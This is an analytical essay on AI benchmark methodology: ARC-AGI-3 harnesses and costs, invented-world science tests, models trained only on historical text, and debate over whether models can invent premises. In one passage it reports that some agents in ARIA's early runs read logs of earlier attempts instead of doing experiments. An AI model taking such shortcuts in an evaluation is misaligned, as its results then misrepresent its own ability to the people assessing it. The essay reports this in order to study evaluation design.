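In July, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol performed so poorly and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

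OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves. The other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of dropping it. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Chollet replied that a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it is unacceptable, but that general settings available to every customer are fair. He accepted that this could make it harder to treat companies equally, and asked them to report their settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now shows results from both harnesses.

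The foundation had good reasons to be wary. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried these harnesses on the others. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. The harness evidently contained strategies, devised by people, that suited only some games. The foundation also published a program that, like a small version of Block's machine, scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

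### Which score measures the model

The case for the standard harness is that it gives every model the same software. If a model doesn't write down what it will need later, that is arguably the model's failure, since a capable student takes useful notes. A developer's own adapter could also hide a model's weakness, much as a long context window, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, hides the lack of long-term memory.

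Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points more than with the standard harness at maximum effort. She also objects to headlines that compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, because Sol's score came from the standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7 per cent. OpenAI gave the adapter score when it announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3.

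One argument for the adapter is that the human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so comparing them with a model whose reasoning is erased after each move doesn't hold the starting context constant. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so the same software can handicap one company's models more than another's. As far as anyone has reported, the adapter contains no information about the games.

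The 96.7 per cent result is less damaging to the model than it looks, because an adapter that knows nothing about a game can't work out its rules, so the model must have done so. But the result complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the benefit in that run probably came from a better record of the game.

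The adapter score is therefore better for comparing models with people. It measures what a model can learn in a new game when it keeps track of what has happened, as people do. The standard score also depends on how well a model takes notes under an unusual restriction, which may be useful to know but is a different skill. Neither score is enough on its own for comparing models with each other, because the ranking changes between them. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and loses by 2 with the adapters.

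### Systems that start with very different knowledge

Because the puzzles need little knowledge, systems that have never processed text can attempt them too. The scores below come from different sets of puzzles and games, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | What it starts with | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Weights trained on a vast body of text | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
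| Frieder's contest agents | A smaller open model and software built for the contest | – | 87.2% | 75.6% |
| mvakde's transformer | Random weights and about 1,000 puzzles | 44% | 7% | – |
| AlexNot | Hand-written ideas about shapes and a search method | – | 13.3% | – |

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents built on an open 176-billion-parameter language model, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. For the grid puzzles, several agents write and test programs that might reproduce the examples, and another agent checks and revises their answers. For the games, each agent tries a few moves to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. The model's weights don't change during a game, so everything the agent learns about the game is in its context window and its files.

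At the other extreme, mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from random weights. This took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the new grids. This is fair because every solver sees those examples, but the network was trained on all the test puzzles together, while a person takes them one at a time. When mvakde trained on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20 per cent.

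This system has priors too. Its design gives the network each cell's position in the grid. When mvakde gave it only each cell's place in a sequence, the score fell to 24 per cent. The network also learned from rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles, which builds in the assumption that such changes usually don't matter. mvakde would prefer to do without these copies.

Other small systems do about as well. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, with about 7 million parameters, scored around 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which learns from a single puzzle with no earlier training, scored between 20 and 34 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a newer network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

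Case and Danger's AlexNot searches for programs that compress a puzzle's examples, without using a neural network. Its method is a practical relative of Solomonoff induction. It generates candidate programs, keeps and varies the better ones, and uses hand-written pattern detectors based on core knowledge to decide what to try. It keeps many hypotheses at once, with different probabilities. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard.

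The small systems solve a large share of ARC-AGI-1 with no knowledge of language, history or science. In that sense, its designers succeeded in making puzzles for which most stored knowledge is useless.

But solvers can still bring different knowledge to a puzzle that requires little of it. A frontier model learned in training how to write a program, test a guess and keep a record of failed attempts, and these methods will help it with coloured grids even though its knowledge of law won't. We can't tell from the scores alone how much of the jump from 7 to 96 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 comes from such methods.

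The small systems are easier to compare because anyone can count the puzzles mvakde's network learned from and read the assumptions in AlexNot's code. Chollet's formula requires both the amount of experience and the built-in assumptions, and outsiders know neither for frontier models. The clearest evidence about learning efficiency therefore comes from the systems with the lowest scores, though some of the credit for their performance belongs to the people who chose the assumptions.

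### Practice on similar puzzles

The foundation thinks frontier models have had a lot of practice on the grid puzzles. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that a hidden test puzzle would no longer be very new. The *ARC-AGI-3* report says this has probably happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether developers intended it or not.

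Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of digits in a test, with no mention of ARC-AGI and no explanation of what the digits stood for. In its reasoning, the model still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to those digits. It must have encountered ARC-AGI material in training. However, the public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model's familiarity with the format doesn't prove that Google trained it on millions of imitations.

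mvakde argues that language models have learned to solve ARC puzzles, not to reason in general. If o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 had reflected a general ability, mvakde says, it should have carried over to ARC-AGI-2, but every model's score fell sharply. This is weaker than it sounds, because ARC-AGI-2 is also much harder for people, who need about ten times as long per puzzle.

The smaller models in ARC Prize's table provide better evidence that practice on grids has raised ARC-AGI-2 scores. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which uses simple games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. If these models could infer unfamiliar rules as well as their ARC-AGI-2 scores suggest, they should have made more progress in the games. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and small models may be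 weak at those.

The same doubt applies to the frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3. The models can't have memorised the private games, whose mechanics differ from those of the public ones. But Astra was released more than five months after the benchmark launched, which was long enough for a developer to create many similar games for training. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to know whether it did.

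Even with such practice, a model has to work out each new game's rules from a few moves. Astra did this in fewer moves than most people who finished, which is fast learning within the game. Practice would still lower its score under Chollet's formula. The human testers weren't beginners either, since many had probably played video games for years and knew to try every key and look for something that changes.

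### The cost of a solution

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, on the grounds that intelligence means solving problems with few resources. Astra scored 99.9 per cent at a cost of $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $13 to $21 a game. Astra used fewer moves than people but cost around 20 times as much per game.

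More reasoning can reduce the total cost of a run. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium effort, at a cost of $48,090, and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, at a cost of $26,098. At maximum effort, the model used more reasoning on each move but needed far fewer moves.

AlexNot spends $0.000035 per puzzle, thousands of times less than the roughly $0.42 allowed by the contest's limit of $50 for 120 puzzles. But it leaves most puzzles unsolved, and in its present form it couldn't solve the rest on any budget. A fair comparison of its efficiency with that of the contest's winners would look at the cost of reaching the same score.

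The cost figures also cover different things. mvakde's 67 cents includes all the training, starting from random weights, as well as the test, while ARC Prize's figures for language models include only the test. Adding a share of the pretraining cost would make the language models look much more expensive on ARC-AGI alone. But it would be unfair to attribute all of that cost to a few hundred puzzles, since the same training also lets the models write software and translate Kalamang.

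### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

A high average on difficult puzzles doesn't show that a model will get an easy question right every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this with 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They began with questions that at least one of five models had got wrong and that at least three out of four people could answer. They grouped each with three close variants, which might change the names or rearrange the picture.

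They put every question to 18 models six times. On a single try, the best five models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. The strict measure estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. For a question that a model answers correctly c times out of six, the chance that four randomly chosen tries are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

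where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from c. One wrong answer in six reduces this from 1 to 5/15, or one third. The score for the group is the product of its four questions' scores. On this measure, the best five models averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent.

The fall from 98 to 92 is partly expected, because 16 correct answers in a row are less likely than one. If Astra's errors were spread randomly across questions, an accuracy of 97.8 per cent would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 per cent of the time. Astra reached 92 per cent because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

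Each person answered a question only once, without variants, and 90.8 per cent of those answers were correct, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores. We therefore can't tell whether people would beat 86 per cent if they were tested in the same way as the models. The choice of questions also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the exam contains only questions that one of them had already got wrong.

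Errors in visual perception, rather than reasoning, account for 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, especially misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Reducing the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only three on visual ones. People showed roughly the opposite pattern, doing best on the visual questions and worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

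In 8 per cent of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, as earlier models did with altered riddles. Three of the four human testers made the same mistake on a question about an event that never happened, answering with the name of a real treaty.

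## Tests in invented worlds and with models trained only on old texts

A model that answers the familiar version of an altered question is recalling an answer instead of working one out. Researchers can prevent this by basing questions on invented facts that appear in no training text. They can also train a new model only on text written before a real fact was discovered. Inventing facts is cheaper and works with any existing model, but only the second method lets researchers use a real scientific discovery as the test.

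### Worlds with unfamiliar laws

ARIA, a British research funding agency, built five simulated worlds whose laws differ from those on Earth. The worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five hidden rules. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to separate reasoning from recalling data.

Albert, a system of several language-model agents, explores each world. According to ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), an "explorer" first makes observations with the three to six instruments available. A "theorist" then proposes hypotheses and experiments, a "director" picks the most useful one to test, and a "technician" runs the experiment. The cycle repeats until the director submits a theory or 24 hours pass. The theorist forms hypotheses by induction or abduction,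 but designing a good test also requires deducing where two hypotheses predict different results.

GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the world of cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 found all but one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics, and some of the rules in these three worlds were not found by any model. If each world has exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini at most 16. ARIA reports that scores had risen significantly in the previous six months.

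The scoring is generous. ARIA runs each model three times in each world and counts only the best run, so a model that fully solves a world one time in three on average has about a 70 per cent chance of full marks. It doesn't penalise wrong rules, so a long list of guesses can't lower the score. ARIA gives no human scores for comparison, so it is hard to say whether three rules out of five is a poor result.

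In early runs, some agents tried to read logs of previous attempts, which were visible in shared folders, instead of doing experiments to find the rules themselves. ARIA doesn't treat this as irrational, since old logs are useful evidence, but an agent that reads them has a larger starting context than one that doesn't. As with Clara's exam mark, you couldn't tell the difference from the submitted theory alone. ARIA now isolates the runs from each other and restricts what the agents can remember.

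### Physics in everyday words

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave every model the same fixed list of observations, so none could gain an advantage by choosing better experiments. There were three worlds:

- In the F = mv world, force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. A block moves at full pace as soon as someone pulls it and stops when the pull ends.
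- In the Aristotelian world, heavier things fall faster, a cart stops soon after the pushing does, and smoke rises of its own accord.
- In Decay World, everything one can measure directly shrinks by 1 per cent a second, including a pendulum's swing and a hot cup's temperature.

The models read 10 to 12 observations in plain language and had to find rules that explained them all, without using words such as "acceleration" or "energy". Each model then rewrote its rules in a precise form, predicted what would happen in new situations, and checked its own work, with a new session for each step. Only the final text carried over between sessions. Finding the rules is induction, and predicting from them is mostly deduction. To pass, a run had to get the rules, the rewriting and every prediction right. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to form a well-organised set.

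| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

The models understood the F = mv world more often than these totals suggest. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five runs and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. Without the requirement for well-organised rules, 9 of the 15 runs would have passed. Gemini's failures were more serious because in four of its five runs it reverted to Newton's law that force determines acceleration.

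In Decay World, the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were wrong. Most often they had assumed that energy was what decayed and calculated everything else from that. In one observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which matches a loss of 1 per cent of the swing each second. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy lost 1 per cent a second, the swing would lose only half a per cent a second and would still be about 6.1 cm after 100 seconds.

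This mistake is a good example of knowledge lowering performance, because a model that had never heard of energy couldn't have made it. However, Decay World's rule is somewhat ambiguous. Length and area are both measurable, but if the sides of a square shrink by 1 per cent a second, its area shrinks by about 2 per cent. A careful physicist might also want some underlying quantity that determines which measurements follow the rule.

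A model can still use recall in the Aristotelian world, because many textbooks describe Aristotle's physics. Zhang chose it because those books nearly always present it as a mistake, and a model has to set that judgment aside. Zhang also marked strictly, counting it against Claude that it promised not to assume a feather falls like an iron ball, since even rejecting the modern idea showed knowledge of it. A human physicist who wrote the same sentence would probably get credit for being careful.

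In 22 of the 30 runs with a mistake in the physics, the model's review of its own work found none. The automatic marking, done by Claude and GPT models, also had problems. A human audit settled the disagreements between the two markers. GPT's verdict matched the audit in 14 of the 17 disputed Aristotelian cases, but in only 2 of the 12 from the F = mv world.

### Learning from supplied documents

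Most tasks in *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) give a model new rules outright and test whether it can learn and use them. Experts prepared 500 sets of documents, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented drone system. They made up new facts, altered real ones or chose very obscure ones, and spent about 20 hours on each set and its tasks. The average input is about 10,000 tokens long.

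The 1,899 tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements each, and an answer must meet all of a task's requirements to pass. The ten models tested solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. In one task, a user wanted to send dangerous goods by drone in gusty wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that didn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but the safe alternative it wrote left out a compulsory request for airspace and the details of the delivery, so it met two of the four requirements and failed the task.

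All-or-nothing marking may understate how well the models grasp the documents. A model that met each requirement 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. Some requirements concern format, and 35 per cent of GPT-5.1's failed answers had formatting errors. But 55 per cent ignored something in the documents and 62 per cent misapplied something (an answer can have several faults), so most failures weren't only about formatting.

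The models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment. They solved about 12 per cent of these tasks on average, compared with 17 to 19 per cent in the other categories. Dou and colleagues describe this as induction being harder than deduction. They use "deduction" loosely, since advising on a legal case also takes judgement. Input length may explain part of the gap, because the inductive tasks had longer inputs, about 17,000 tokens on average, and every model's overall score fell as inputs got longer.

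Without the documents, a model solved less than 1 per cent of the tasks, which suggests that the answers weren't already in its weights. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even a model that knew most of the facts would rarely meet all the requirements. A few of the facts are also public. For example, to meet one requirement, a model must give the production budget of a Star Wars film as stated in one of the documents.

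The problem also proved difficult in later studies. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve methods of helping models with CL-bench and found limited gains over supplying the full documents. In *CLBench-V*, which adds images, the best of six models scored only 0.28. But the ten models in the original test date from 2025, and Zhang's models date from spring 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose so fast during 2026 that these results may be a poor guide to the best models now.

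### What a model still knows in an invented world

In a world with invented facts, a model can't rely on stored answers, but it can still use methods it learned in training. A model that encounters the F = mv world has already learned that laws are often simple proportions, that it should compare light objects with heavy ones, and that one law may follow from another. An invented world could break every law on Earth and still use only familiar kinds of rules. ARIA keeps its rules secret so that they don't end up in training data, so outsiders can't judge how unfamiliar they are. The agency itself asks whether worlds that language models helped design might suit language models too well.

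Human scientists would bring the same methods to these worlds, so the tests are still suitable for comparing models with scientists. But the tests can't show whether a model could have come up with the methods and concepts of modern physics itself. Researchers need a model that has never read any modern physics to test that.

### General relativity from the knowledge of 1911

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing for AGI by giving an AI system only the knowledge available before 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Unlike the reasoner in the argument about a falling apple, the system would start with the results of centuries of experiments and with special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

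The computer scientist David Harel and four colleagues have proposed a more detailed procedure, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and its training procedure.
2. A committee then chooses a historical breakthrough and collects everything known before it, leaving out anything later.
3. The testers describe the unsolved problem to the system, without pointing to the clues that turned out to be important.
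4. The system can ask for experiments. The testers give it the results if the experiment was possible at the time, and otherwise it has to propose another.
5. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The developers submit their system first, so they can't tailor it to a particular discovery. Allowing experiments also makes the test fairer, because physicists of the time could run them too. The proposal leaves several things undecided, including how much time and computation the system may use and how many discoveries it must make. A comparison from a fixed starting context would need to limit computation as well as knowledge.

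Passing this test would be impressive, but failing it would show very little, because thousands of physicists who could clearly reason had the knowledge of 1911 and didn't find general relativity. A more informative test would include many discoveries of varying difficulty and give credit for partial success, so that one could compare systems that all fall short of Einstein.

### A model trained on text from before 1900

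Michael Hla built GPT-1900, a small model with about 3.3 billion parameters, for this kind of experiment. He trained it on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that he then trained further on physics texts, on examples of how to respond, and finally by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict the physics of that period.

The prompts present evidence for the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation or radioactive decay. In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal only if its frequency is high enough, no matter how bright it is. The model has to work out why nineteenth-century physics can't explain the evidence, which is much easier than inventing quantum theory. Version 6 scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, but this is probably somewhat too high because he chose the point in training at which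 the score was highest. He recommends version 11 as the best.

The prompts also gave GPT-1900 a lot of help. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results and didn't know which of them would overturn their theories. If there were 1,000 candidates and a prompt picked out the three that mattered, that choice would provide about 27 bits of information. By Achille and Soatto's formula, 27 useful bits make a search more than 100 million times faster. A prompt can therefore make a discovery much easier without mentioning the answer.

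Reinforcement learning can introduce hints as well. If the grader knows modern physics and prefers answers that resemble it, the model will gradually move towards modern physics even though its training texts are all old. To avoid this, the grader could reward only qualities that a physicist in 1900 could have checked, such as consistency and fit with the measurements.

Hla has also trained *GPT-1905*, a model of the same size, on about 40 billion tokens of text from before 1905, which includes Max Planck's early work but not special relativity. Another of his models, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, has a context window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. That leaves little room for the long chains of reasoning that current models use for hard problems.

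### Talkie

Talkie is a larger model, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. For comparison, they used the same design and amount of computation to train a "modern twin" on web text.

Researchers tested whether models that had read nothing about digital computers could learn to program in Python. The models saw a few example programs in their context window and had 100 attempts at each new problem. Those trained on old text did far worse than modern ones, though they improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct answers were single lines of code or small changes to an example. One problem included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter forward five places in the alphabet, and asked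 for the function that decodes it. Talkie, one of the models trained on old text, solved it by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions, but with 100 attempts, the edit could also have been luck. The modern twin learned from web text, which includes a lot of code, so its lead isn't evidence that it learns better. On general tests, too, much of Talkie's disadvantage came from lacking modern knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed questions that would make no sense in 1930, the gap roughly halved, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic.

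Some later information got into Talkie anyway, including facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and a little about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books. A few facts about Roosevelt do little harm, but a modern introduction to an old physics book could reveal the discovery that a test is about. Testers can look for leaks by asking about later events, but a model may have absorbed something useful that doesn't show up in its answers.

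Levine and colleagues also used modern models to train Talkie to hold a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its responses, and Claude Opus 4.6 chatted with it to produce further training examples. The researchers acknowledge that this influenced Talkie's behaviour. An earlier version started to write in the style of internet lists after similar training. Modern ideas about physics could get in the same way, so the researchers hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future.

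### Too little old text

| Model | Text from before | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 7 |
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | 3.3 billion | 40 billion | 12 |
| Talkie | 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 |

Qwen3's training text is about 140 times as long as Talkie's and 1,600 times as long as GPT-1900's. The difference in computation is even larger. By the usual formula, Talkie's main training took about 2 × 10²² operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶, a limit about 5,000 times Talkie's total.

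We can therefore learn almost nothing about large models from the failures of such small ones. GPT-3 failed on ARC-AGI-1, for example, but some later language models can infer the rules of its simple puzzles. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. But even GPT-4o, a stronger model, failed nearly all the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A model at the original ChatGPT's level would be very unlikely to find general relativity, even if much stronger ones could.

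A success would be more informative than a failure, since larger models would probably do at least as well, but only if the testers could rule out leaks and hints. If models trained on old text kept improving at small discoveries as they grew, as they do at Python, researchers could also estimate what a larger model might achieve.

Researchers could also make better use of the existing text. Scanned books contain many transcription errors. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Modern AI systems transcribe more accurately but sometimes insert modern facts. Researchers could also improve a model's reasoning without adding later knowledge by having it practise on mathematics problems from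 old textbooks, with automatic checks of the answers.

### Whether models can invent premises

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can’t jump* that current language models couldn't have invented general relativity, whatever their size. He follows a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine, in which a scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences to test against experience. Zahavy thinks that models can manage the deduction but not the jump.

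He concedes that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed Einstein's work. By 1913 the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, who was helping Einstein, had nearly the right equations, but he wrongly concluded that they didn't agree with Newton's law where gravity is weak. This set their project back more than two years.

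Zahavy argues that induction couldn't have supplied the axioms, because the data gave physicists no reason to replace Newton's theory. The theory was extremely accurate, and its only known discrepancy was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost no error left to reduce, and it might have added a planet rather than adopt a more complicated geometry. Deduction couldn't have supplied the axioms either, because it has to start from them.

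The remaining form of reasoning is abduction, which Einstein used to conclude that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. In 1907 he realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at once, so they seem to fall together, as they would on Earth. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached his conclusion by simulating physical sensations, which language models have never had, and calls the models "structurally incapable" of this step. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens.

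### Objections to Zahavy's argument

One of Zahavy's own examples counts against the claim that models can't do abduction. He says solving an ARC puzzle takes an "abductive leap", because a few pairs of grids are too little data for statistics and come with no instructions. The best models now solve nearly all of these puzzles. He adds that the puzzles involve no physical simulation, but this narrows his claim from abduction in general to abduction that begins with an imagined physical experience.

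The narrower claim is doubtful too. Einstein may well have used remembered sensations, but that doesn't show they were necessary. Newton's mechanics already implies that objects released in an accelerating box will seem to fall together, so a model could deduce this without having felt anything. Physics texts also report that all objects fall at the same rate under gravity. The remaining step, the abductive one, is to treat the match as a law of nature instead of a coincidence, and it isn't clear how a body would help with that.

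Einstein also had a sign of error to work from. Zahavy himself explains that Einstein was troubled by a conflict between theories, because Newton's gravity acted at a distance while electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy accepts that a model could find such a conflict, much as it might find a bug in a program. The model would still have to treat the conflict as important enough to pursue for years, even though Newton's predictions were nearly perfect. A person could solve this problem of choosing goals by telling the model what to work on, but that would be another hint.

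The tests in invented worlds don't settle the dispute. GPT-5.5 must have proposed some correct hypotheses about ARIA's chemistry that it hadn't read anywhere, but it could run experiments for up to 24 hours, while Zahavy is concerned with discoveries that have hardly any data behind them.

Hassabis's test wouldn't settle it either, because the model would be trained on everything up to 1911, and Einstein had already set out the equivalence of gravity and acceleration in a review article he wrote in 1907. The model would therefore start with the premise that Zahavy says it couldn't invent, and would have to find the rest, above all that gravity is the curvature of space and time. A cut-off at the end of 1906 would test the jump better, because the model would know special relativity but not the equivalence principle. However, it would leave even less text for training.

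## New results drawn from knowledge the models already hold

The leading models of 2026 have no such shortage of text, since they have read much of what scientists have published. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel began asking in 2023 why all that reading hadn't led to a single discovery, a question that the blog Marginal Revolution quotes in full in *Dwarkesh’s Question* (2025). Patel argued that even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised so much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that models had probably made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025 Cowen was less sure, and Patel reported that nobody had given him a good answer. A month later Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar complaint. According to Slashdot,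 he thought AI was only filling in the blanks between existing facts.

The writer Scott Alexander replied in 2025 that people don't see all the consequences of what they know either. In epistemic logic, this means they aren't logically omniscient. Millions of people looked at accurate maps of the Atlantic without suspecting that the continents had moved. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace realised that nature could do the same. Such connections look obvious only afterwards. Someone who knows a million facts has about 500 billion pairs to consider, which would take about 16,000 years at one pair a second.

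This is a good reason not to expect a model to find every connection, but it doesn't explain why models found none. Scientists know far less than a language model and still make discoveries. *AI daydreaming*, an essay by the writer Gwern, suggests this is because people's minds keep wandering over what they know, while a chatbot computes only when prompted. Gwern proposes that a model should continually pick pairs of concepts and look for links, with a second model judging the results. Most of that computation would produce nothing, but the few good ideas could become training data for cheaper models.

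### Facts a model has stored but can't combine

Experiments from the same period suggest another explanation. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The models could then answer questions about Hawthorne, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they did no better than chance. Real facts gave a similar result. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time.

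Reversing such a fact takes one step of strict deduction, and the models had no trouble with it when the fact was in the context window. Balesni, Korbak and Evans found something similar with pairs of facts in *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024). Suppose a model learns from one document who Anna's husband is, and from another where he was born. When the models they trained had to say immediately where Anna's husband was born, they could only guess. They did much better when they could first write down the husband's name.

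Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave models the same information either through further training or in the context window. The models generally drew more conclusions, including reversals and simple syllogisms, when the information was in the context window. Further training worked better when a model first wrote out some consequences of the information and the researchers added these to the training text.

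This evidence comes from models from 2023 to 2025, most of them small, but it suggests why a model could have learned both halves of a discovery without connecting them. If one paper reports that a drug lowers some protein and another reports that the protein causes a disease, the model may never connect the two facts until both are in its context window. A model that reasons at length in writing can put them there itself, provided it recalls both.

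Where a model holds its information also complicates the idea of a fixed starting context. Two systems can have exactly the same facts, one in its weights and the other in its prompt, and differ in what they can deduce from them. To give them an equal start, an examiner has to match the location of the information as well as its content.

### Three theorems from the autumn of 2026

Patel's question has since been answered, at least in mathematics. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) dates one milestone to 8 September, when OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion. Three other results are especially useful here because they differ in form.

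OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians already knew that local smoothing would imply two other famous conjectures, so the new proof settled all three in every dimension. One of the other two, the Kakeya conjecture, concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle, and mathematicians had proved its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

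In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. In December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. It concerns linear operators, which are rules for transforming vectors, such as rotations and stretches. With complex numbers, every operator on a space of two or more finite dimensions maps some smaller subspace into itself. Mathematicians had wanted to know for decades whether this also holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, for operators that stretch vectors by no more than some fixed factor. Claude's counterexample shows that it does not. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the paper is five pages long, that an internal model found the argument, and that Anthropic's researchers and proof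 checkers confirmed it.

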